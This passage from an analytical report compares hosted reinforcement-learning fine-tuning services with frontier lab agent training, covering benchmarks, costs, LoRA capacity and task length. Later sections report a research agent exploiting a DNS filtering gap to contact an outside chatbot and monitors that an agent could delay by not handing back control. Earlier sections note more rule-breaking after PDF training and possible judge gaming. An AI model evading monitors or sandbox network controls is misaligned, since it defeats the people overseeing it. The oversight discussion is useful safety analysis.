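| Reading charts | Chartography, without tools | 15.9% | 16.1% | +0.2 (−2.6 to 2.8) |
| Code changes | SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% | +5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Code changes | Terminal-Bench 2.1, training harness | 63.9% | 70.3% | +6.3 (2.4 to 10.6) |
| Code changes | Terminal-Bench 2.1, another harness | 65.8% | 67.4% | +1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4) |
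| Code changes | SWE-bench Verified | 73.3% | 72.8% | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.8) |

AutomationBench is the most useful of these tests for judging tool use because another group built it and a program checks the results. The two baselines differ because Tinker served two versions of the model, and the researchers compared each trained model with the matching version.

In one task, the agent had to send statements to clients with outstanding balances, following the company's usual policy. A message in the inbox set a minimum balance, but the untrained model never opened the inbox and sent a statement to a client below the minimum. The model trained on office tools read the message and sent only the correct statement. Across all tasks, the trained model opened neither the inbox nor the messaging app Slack in 41 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for the untrained model.

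An agent trained on questions about PDFs improved by 8 points on the same benchmark, even though it had never used office software in training. It apparently learned a general habit of looking for information before acting. But the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7 to 40.0 percent. For the agent trained on office tools, that share fell from 37.3 to 32.5 percent. Its training reward dropped to zero or below when it made a forbidden change, while the PDF training had no such penalty. A customer who relies on this kind of transfer should therefore test for harmful actions as well as completed tasks.

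The coding results are less consistent. The gain on Terminal-Bench was 6.3 points in one harness and 1.6 in another, although the two intervals overlap, so the harness may not be the cause of the difference. On code repositories kept out of training, the model gained 8.6 points at the reasoning effort used in training but only 2.4 at full effort, with an interval that includes zero. A customer should test the agent with the harness and settings it will use in production.

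Surge AI benefits commercially if its datasets look effective, and it built four of the study's twelve main benchmarks. Mehta and Chen searched for overlap between the training data and the benchmarks and found very little. A bigger concern is that GPT-6.1 Sol graded both the training and several of the tests, using the same prompt in training and on GDP.pdf, so the trained model may have learned what this judge accepts. When another model regraded HANDBOOK.md, the gain was almost unchanged at 13.1 points. AutomationBench doesn't have this problem because its grader isn't a language model.

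The intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not for random variation between training runs. Each trained model comes from one run, and the repeat tests used the same checkpoints. A second training run on the same data might have produced a larger or smaller gain.

### Other studies of hosted training

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) of Surge AI report larger coding gains in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained LoRA weights for Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding and terminal tasks. The model's score rose from 67.4 to 82.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 31.0 to 43.4 percent on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and from 5 to 25 percent on SWE-Marathon. The gains covered six benchmarks and three harnesses, so the weaker transfer in the Nemotron study seems less likely to be a general rule. The abstract doesn't name a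 training service, so these results are evidence for LoRA training on such tasks, not for Tinker specifically.

Some agent research uses Tinker without testing reinforcement learning. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) describes an agent that switches between specialized LoRA add-ons, each apparently trained by supervised learning on 20,000 rows of data. The researchers tested each condition on 50 held-out tasks and ran the experiment only once because of the computing cost.

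Prime Intellect's Lab has much less public evidence. Its release announcement included no before-and-after scores, and there doesn't yet seem to be an independent study of an agent trained on Lab. More than 10,000 runs by May 2026 show that customers use the service, but many could have been failed experiments.

### Missing comparisons

OpenAI chose which customers to present, and this selection alone can produce large apparent gains. If 50 customers trained agents and none improved, but each measured gain had a standard error of 3 points, the largest measured gain would still be almost 7 points on average. The true gains are probably not zero, because several customers' agents also changed their behaviour in ways that are hard to attribute to chance, such as Cognition's shift to parallel calls. But the average customer probably gained less than the customers OpenAI presented.

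None of the customer results in the talks includes a score for the original model with a better prompt. Hang advises customers to improve their prompts before training, but doesn't say how much each one gained from doing so. Some of the learned behaviour looks easy to request in a prompt, such as starting several searches at once, or reading the inbox and looking for company rules before changing anything. A model may not follow such instructions reliably, so training could still help, but the published results don't show how much.

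Mehta and Chen come closest to testing this. When they tested the PDF agent without its tools, they also gave both models a system prompt like the one used in training, and the trained model stayed 5.0 points ahead. With an extra turn to check the answer as well, the lead was 3.8 points (interval −0.4 to 7.8). They didn't run a similar test for the office tools, where better instructions might have helped the untrained model more.

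Comparisons with newer models are also rare. Mehta and Chen compare their trained model only with the model it started from. Tehrani and colleagues compared their trained GPT-5 with other companies' models and found that it wrote the most correct kernels, followed by Claude Opus 4.5, but both models are now old. A customer deciding today would need to compare a trained open-weight model with an untrained current model, including the cost of running each.

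Training doesn't always make agents cheaper to run. OpenAI's customers emphasize fewer tool calls and faster responses, but Mehta and Chen's trained models wrote between 1.23 and 2.07 times as many tokens per attempt as the untrained model, with the largest increase on SWE-bench Pro V2. Some of the improvement may therefore come from writing more tokens on each task, and an untrained model might achieve part of it with a second attempt.

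### When the gain is worth the cost

Mehta and Chen don't say what their training runs cost, so their gains can't be converted directly into a price per point. A customer can still estimate how many tasks an agent must handle before training pays for itself:

tasks needed = C / (g × v − k)

C is the one-off cost, g is the gain in success rate, v is the value of one additional success, and k is the extra running cost per task.

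Suppose training produces the 12.7-point gain from AutomationBench, each extra success saves $5 of staff time, and the trained agent costs 5 cents more per task. Training that costs $2,500, about the same as in the earlier Tinker example, pays for itself after roughly 4,300 tasks. If building the environment, writing the tasks and checking the grader bring the total to $40,000, breaking even takes about 68,000 tasks. A customer who expects to replace the model after six months would then need to run about 375 tasks a day to recover the $40,000.

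The result depends heavily on how much a better prompt alone would have gained, and that comparison is missing. If the prompt would have gained 8 of the 12.7 points, training adds only 4.7, and the $40,000 project needs about 216,000 tasks to break even.

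## How close does hosted training come to the agent training that AI labs do?

Hosted services use much the same training method as AI labs, and customers of open-weight services can start from a lab's finished model. But labs train on far more rollouts and more kinds of task, and they can change software that hosting companies don't let customers change. OpenAI's customers are further behind because they can't train the company's strongest models.

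Labs that release their weights tend to disclose the most about how they train. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by Z.ai, is a useful example because Tinker customers can now train a later version of the same model, GLM-5.3. After the initial pre-training, Z.ai trained GLM-5 in six stages:

1. Mid-training on another 1.55 trillion tokens of text and code, with contexts of up to 200K tokens.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of conversation, reasoning, coding and tool use.
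3. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools.
4. Reinforcement learning on agent tasks.
5. Reinforcement learning on general qualities such as accuracy and style.
6. A final stage to recover skills that had weakened along the way.

A hosted agent run corresponds to the fourth stage, usually with a much narrower set of tasks.

Closed labs disclose less. OpenAI has trained models for its own agents, such as Codex and Deep Research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the safeguards around the company's reinforcement learning in some detail, but doesn't give the number of environments, the rollout length, the total computing power, or the size of the company's largest planned run, which was on hold at the time.

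The table below therefore relies mostly on Z.ai and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. One of the context lengths comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the rollout count is for R1-Zero, a DeepSeek reasoning model from early 2025.

| | AI labs | Hosted services |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Their own newest models, including unreleased ones | Released open-weight models; o4-mini and GPT-5 from OpenAI |
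| Weights trained | Apparently all of GLM-5's, except one frozen attention component | Usually LoRA; all the weights on some services |
| Tasks | GLM-5: over 10,000 software environments, plus terminal and search tasks | About 100 to 1,700 tasks in published agent runs |
| Context length | About 200K tokens for GLM-5, 1M for DeepSeek-V4 | 32K to 256K on Tinker |
| Rollouts | 5.3 million for R1-Zero | 51,200 in Prime Intellect's sample configuration |
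| Control of the algorithm | Complete | A few settings on Agent RFT; the loss function and loop on Tinker |
| Access to reasoning | Text and internal activity | Text on Tinker; only token counts on Foundry |
| Harness | The lab's own | Often the customer's own |
| Internet access | None for agents in OpenAI's frontier training | Whatever the customer's tools allow |

### Customers start where the lab stopped

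A customer who trains GLM-5.3 builds on the training Z.ai has already done. GLM-5's mid-training included about 10 million pairs of reported software problems and proposed code changes, totaling 160 billion unique tokens. A run of 51,200 rollouts at 20,000 tokens each produces about 1 billion tokens. That is too few to teach a model software engineering from scratch, but the customer only has to adapt a model that can already do it.

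A better starting model also makes reinforcement learning more productive. With groups of eight, raising the success rate from 1 to 20 percent produces about 11 times as many useful groups from the same number of rollouts.

Z.ai takes this into account when it chooses mathematics and science problems. It keeps problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solves but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, can solve. The problems are therefore hard but known to be solvable. A customer could screen its own tasks the same way.

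The disadvantage is that starting models age quickly. DeepSeek described V4-Flash, the smaller of its V4 models, in June 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's September successor reached a rating of 3,471 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, compared with 3,289 for V4-Flash and 3,348 for the larger V4-Pro. The gains on agent tasks were bigger. A customer who had spent those three months training V4-Flash would have needed to check whether the result still beat the new model.

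Getting access to the strongest models is a harder problem for customers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that open models lagged behind closed ones on coding-agent tasks, though *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports substantially narrowing the gap. The newest OpenAI model that customers can train is GPT-5, from August 2025. A year later, OpenAI was training Astra, whose hacking skills were so strong that the company thought it might reach the highest risk level in its safety framework. If a task needs abilities that Astra has and GPT-5 lacks, better tools and graders may not make up the difference.

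### More rollouts and more kinds of task

Environment counts are hard to compare because companies count environments differently. On Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, one environment is a package that can contain thousands of tasks. Z.ai's 10,000 software environments probably each contain one project with a problem to fix. The Hub's 1,000 packages could therefore hold more or fewer tasks than Z.ai used.

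The variety of work is a clearer difference. Z.ai trained one model on software engineering, terminal work and difficult multi-step searches. Cognition trained its model only to choose which files to edit, because that was what its product needed.

The services themselves allow broader training. OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 examples per job, and Lab can mix several environments in one run. Prime Intellect has also used its own environment library to train a general-purpose model, INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them per token. *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues) reports that the model achieves state-of-the-art results for its size in mathematics, code, science and reasoning. Prime Intellect released the model together with the training software, the recipe and many of the environments. A well-funded customer could therefore use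 the same kind of package for broad training, but would have to build or choose many more tasks.

Lab training uses about 100 times as many rollouts as hosted training, mainly because it runs for more steps. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, or 5.3 million rollouts. A single lab step isn't much bigger than a hosted one. In its reasoning stage, Z.ai used groups of 32 and a batch size of 32. If the batch size counts problems, each step had 1,024 rollouts, only twice as many as in Prime Intellect's sample configuration.

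A customer could buy that many rollouts. In the earlier Tinker example, a 20-turn rollout with Inkling 2 Small cost about $0.049, so 5.3 million would cost about $260,000. With Kimi-K3.1-Pro, training alone would cost about $3.4 million. These totals exclude the cost of the tools. A model trained on one narrow task would probably stop improving long before 5.3 million rollouts.

R1-Zero is also an imperfect guide to current agent training because it answered questions without tools. Agent rollouts are longer and take more compute, so a lab may use fewer of them. The number of GPUs is another indication of scale, and the Alibaba production run described earlier used more than 3,000.

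### Can LoRA match full training?

Most hosted services rely on LoRA. If this limited what a model could learn, a larger budget wouldn't close the gap with labs.

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training the same models with each. Its first reinforcement learning experiments used Llama-3.1-8B on two collections of mathematics problems. The researchers chose Llama because Qwen's pre-training had already included data that improved its mathematics, which would have made the effect of reinforcement learning harder to measure. They tried a range of learning rates for each method, since a rate that works well for one may work badly for the other.

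LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training, even at rank 1, the smallest possible. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger and harder set of problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The two methods again had almost identical learning curves, and they scored almost the same on competition problems that weren't in the training data. With both methods, the model learned to check its work and abandon failing approaches.

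LoRA needed the right settings. Its best learning rate was about ten times the best rate for full training. It also worked much better with weights added throughout the model than with weights added only to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Poor settings may explain some of the cases where LoRA did worse than full training.

#### Why a small adapter might be enough

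A reward doesn't contain much information. If a model succeeds with probability p and the reward is either 0 or 1, one reward carries this many bits on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward provides, on average, 1 bit of information per rollout when the model succeeds 50 percent of the time, 0.72 bits at 20 percent and 0.29 bits at 5 percent. The maximum is 1 bit, even if the rollout contains thousands of tokens. In supervised training, every token of the example answer provides information.

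In one mathematics experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At no more than one bit per attempt, the rewards contained at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. By the same measure, the 51,200 rollouts in Prime Intellect's sample configuration provide at most 51,200 bits. A rank-32 adapter adds 262,144 parameters for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, about five times the number of bits.

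The calculation is less exact for agents. A model that searches a company's files may write down what it finds, and training on a successful rollout can reinforce those words. The update might teach the model where the company keeps its annual reports, as well as whether its answer was right. Even so, the adapter has plenty of spare capacity. At 100 bits per rollout, the sample run would provide about 5 million bits, while a rank-32 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 96 million parameters.

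More detailed rewards also carry more information. A grader that counts how many of ten criteria an answer meets has 11 possible scores, which can carry up to 3.5 bits, but this is still small. Feedback on every token is a much bigger change, and Z.ai uses it in GLM-5's final stage, where earlier versions of the model act as teachers. The advantage of each token depends on how much more likely the teacher was to write it than the model being trained. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, which describes adding LoRA to prime-rl, kalomaze likewise warns that LoRA can struggle when a batch contains a lot of new information.

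#### What the experiments leave open

LoRA can have enough capacity and still train poorly. In supervised experiments, Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than they hurt full training, and raising the rank didn't help. The researchers think this happens because LoRA multiplies two small matrices together. Agent training often uses large batches, so it could have a similar problem.

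The reinforcement learning experiments by Thinking Machines Lab all used single-turn mathematics problems without tools. The company also sells LoRA training, so independent tests would be valuable. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to repeat the experiments with Hugging Face software.

Surge AI's results with Kimi K2.7 Code show that LoRA can produce large gains on long coding tasks, but they don't show whether training all the weights would have produced larger ones.

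LoRA also takes less computation, about 67 percent as much as full training according to Hugging Face. Full training has three parts that take roughly equal computation: running the model, calculating how the result depends on each layer's output, and calculating how it depends on each weight. LoRA skips almost all of the third part because the original weights don't change. The overall saving is smaller for an agent. In Gao and colleagues' runs, training took 23 percent of each step's time, so reducing it by a third would shorten the step by about 8 percent.

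Memory matters more to the hosting company. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full training usually needs about ten times as many processors as generating text with the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than generation.

### How long are the tasks?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year.

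The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applies to the 27-hour figure, the range is about 12 to 62 hours.

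The OpenAI and Microsoft examples described earlier allow ten tool calls or ten steps, which looks tiny in comparison. But a task that takes a person 27 hours doesn't take the model 27 hours, and there is no fixed conversion from human time to tool calls. A customer can also raise the step limit. The length of the context is a more useful comparison. With 1,000 tokens per turn and no shortening of the history, different contexts would hold approximately this many turns:

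| Context | Turns |
|---|---|
| Tinker, 32K | 32 |
| Tinker, 64K | 64 |
| GLM-5's supervised training | 200 |
| Tinker, 256K | 256 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1,000 |

Tinker's longest context is slightly longer than the one Z.ai used in GLM-5's supervised training. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a context four times as long, but *DeepSeek-V4* describes the model's retrieval as highly stable only up to 128K tokens. A harness can also continue a rollout past the context limit by summarizing old turns. For open-weight models, context length is not the main difference between labs and hosted services, although customers have to pay for long rollouts.

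Training GLM-5.3 on Tinker with 51,200 rollouts costs about $15,000 if each rollout has 20 turns and about $149,000 if each has 200. These figures exclude the cost of generating text and running tools, and they assume that each rollout trains as a single sequence.

As models improve, customers may have to pay for longer tasks. A group of eight attempts at the same task provides no training signal if every attempt earns the same reward. This happens in fewer than 1 percent of groups at a 50 percent success rate, but in about 66 percent at a 95 percent success rate. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so software tasks near that length should be useful for training, while much shorter ones will often be too easy.

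This doesn't apply to every customer. METR tests mostly software work, and a short task may be difficult for a current model if it involves unfamiliar tools or specialist judgement. In OpenAI's FinQA run, for example, each rollout allowed only ten tool calls, yet the average reward before training was 0.53.

### Which parts of the algorithm can customers change?

A Tinker customer would recognize the core of Z.ai's published method. In the reasoning stage, Z.ai subtracted the group's mean reward from each reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. It clipped the probability ratio at 0.8 and 1.28. It also used IcePop to ignore tokens whose probabilities in the sampler and trainer differed by more than a factor of 2, a stricter limit than the factor of 5 in prime-rl's optional version.

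For agent tasks, Z.ai trained asynchronously and preserved the exact tokens the model had generated, as several hosted services do. It also ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much since the rollout. A Tinker customer could write a similar rule with a custom loss function, but an Agent RFT customer couldn't.

Some of Z.ai's improvements were in lower-level software. In GLM-5's attention method, a component called the indexer selects the 2,048 earlier positions that seem most relevant to the next token. The sampler and trainer may select different positions, much as they may choose different experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Some services record the choice of experts, but recording 2,048 positions for every token would take far more space. At four bytes per position, a 20,000-token rollout would need about 160 MB for each layer that makes its own selection.

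With faster functions that sometimes made different selections from the same numbers, performance fell drastically after a few training steps, so Z.ai switched to a slightly slower function that always makes the same selection. Z.ai also froze the indexer during reinforcement learning to keep training stable. Tinker customers can't replace the selection function, so they depend on Thinking Machines Lab to choose one that works.

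Labs can also adopt new methods sooner. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai used the single-rollout method described earlier, in which a second model predicts the reward. A Tinker customer could probably write something similar, but would have to train and run the second model.

Training a model for one goal after another can weaken skills it learned earlier. To address this, Z.ai uses checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers in the final stage of GLM-5's training. Because the teacher provides feedback on every token, Z.ai needs only one rollout per task and can fill a batch of 1,024 with different tasks. A hosted customer whose agent loses general skills could try the same approach with the original model as the teacher, though many customers may not notice the loss unless they test the agent on work outside its training task.

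### Who can read the model's reasoning?

OpenAI uses much more information to monitor its own training than it gives to customers. According to OpenAI, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. It requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as Sol.

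Agent RFT customers have no documented way to read the model's reasoning, so they have to detect cheating from its actions. Tinker customers can read the reasoning and have another model check it, but they have no equivalent of OpenAI's internal detectors because Tinker's main functions return tokens and log-probabilities, not the model's internal activity.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to generate text. If a text-only monitor added the same proportion to the cost of generating text, the $2,500 Tinker run described earlier would cost about $200 more. That is a small expense if the monitor catches a reward problem early, although a strong monitoring model could cost considerably more.

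A lab can miss problems even with more access. *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a three-week test of OpenAI's July 2026 monitoring by METR and the safety organization Redwood Research. Some monitors ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could delay the check. The test didn't cover the changes OpenAI has made to its monitoring since then.

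### Training the model together with its harness

A lab can design the chat format, the harness and the training data together. During GLM-5's supervised training, Z.ai introduced a format in which a coding agent keeps its reasoning from all earlier turns, so that the model could reuse it instead of working everything out again. DeepSeek made a similar change between V3.2, which discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, and V4, which keeps it, according to a passage from DeepSeek's report quoted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026).

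Z.ai's supervised training data also included rollouts that contained mistakes. Z.ai masked the mistakes, so the model learned from the corrections that followed without learning to make the errors. A Tinker customer can do the same by setting the loss weights of the mistaken tokens to zero.

Customers have one advantage over labs in that they can train the model in the exact harness they will use in production, whereas a lab has to make a model that works for many companies. *DeepSeek-V4* cites strong results on MCPAtlas and Toolathlon, two tests with a wide range of tools, as evidence that the model works beyond DeepSeek's internal software. A company that runs one agent with six tools doesn't need this breadth.

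Tinker, SageMaker and the newer version of Lab let customers train with their own harness. With Agent RFT, OpenAI controls how the model receives its context and tool results during training, so customers have to make their production system resemble OpenAI's. This difference could matter if gains from training in one harness don't carry over well to another, but Surge AI's two studies give mixed evidence on whether they do.

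### OpenAI trains without the live internet

OpenAI's agents now practise on stored web pages. The company tightened its limits over several months in 2026. After an incident involving Hugging Face, it paused research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. In August, it announced stronger sandboxes and network controls, and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models.

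In another incident, on 20 September, a research agent whose task involved finding information about people sent questions to an outside chatbot. It did this by exploiting a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. 林 reports that the job continued for about two and a half hours after the monitoring system raised an alarm and staff began to investigate. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and resumed training on 1 October.

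OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, describes the offline environments the company now uses. Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the agents can search and use websites, but in a stored version of the web. The surrounding systems still have some outside connections, which OpenAI needs to run and monitor its experiments.

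OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the rules for training jobs in November. The jobs run without an internet connection and stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and its output must end within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

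Agent RFT, by contrast, requires the customer's tools to be on the public internet. This is less risky than giving the model an open internet connection, because the service sends calls only to endpoints the customer has listed. But the tools behind those endpoints may have wider access. For example, Cosine's agent could use a browser during training. OpenAI can't fully control what such a tool does on the customer's machines.

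OpenAI distinguishes its research settings from those in which customers use released models, partly because models in development may not have finished safety training. A fine-tuning job falls between the two, because the customer starts with a released model but training changes its behaviour while it is using real tools. The risk is probably lower with GPT-5 than with OpenAI's newest research models, which are much better at hacking.

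With Tinker and other services for open-weight models, the customer decides whether tools can use the internet. A customer can follow OpenAI's example and use a stored set of pages and a sandbox with no outside connection, but the agent then can't practise finding pages outside the collection or dealing with websites that have changed.

OpenAI's security tests also checked whether agents could communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Customers should test for this too, because one rollout could leave an answer where another can find it.

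### Is it the same training on a smaller scale?

The strongest evidence for viewing hosted training as a small version of lab training concerns the algorithm. Z.ai's published formulas closely resemble those that Tinker customers can use, and Prime Intellect's environment format also worked for the broad training of INTELLECT-3. LoRA matched full training on short mathematics problems. On this view, a customer with enough money and good tasks could reproduce much of what an open-weight lab does.

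The opposing argument is that a wider range of tasks and a stronger starting model change what reinforcement learning teaches. A model that never succeeds at a task can't learn it from success, however many rollouts the customer buys. This part of the argument is well supported because it follows directly from how advantages work. OpenAI's customers can't remove this limit by choosing a better algorithm, since OpenAI doesn't let them train its newest models.

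The effect of task variety is less certain. Surge AI's PDF-trained agent improved at office work, so even narrow training can teach general habits. But the agent also broke rules more often. Training on a wider range of tasks might have prevented this, or a penalty for forbidden changes might have been enough alone. The labs' reports don't show which is true, because models trained on more environments are usually also trained with more computing power and better data.

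A company that wants an agent to do one job may benefit from a lab's broader training mostly through the model it starts with. If that model is open-weight, the company gets this benefit without repeating the training. A company trying to build a general agent would have to supply a wide variety of training environments itself, and using a hosted service does little to reduce the cost of building thousands of reliable ones.
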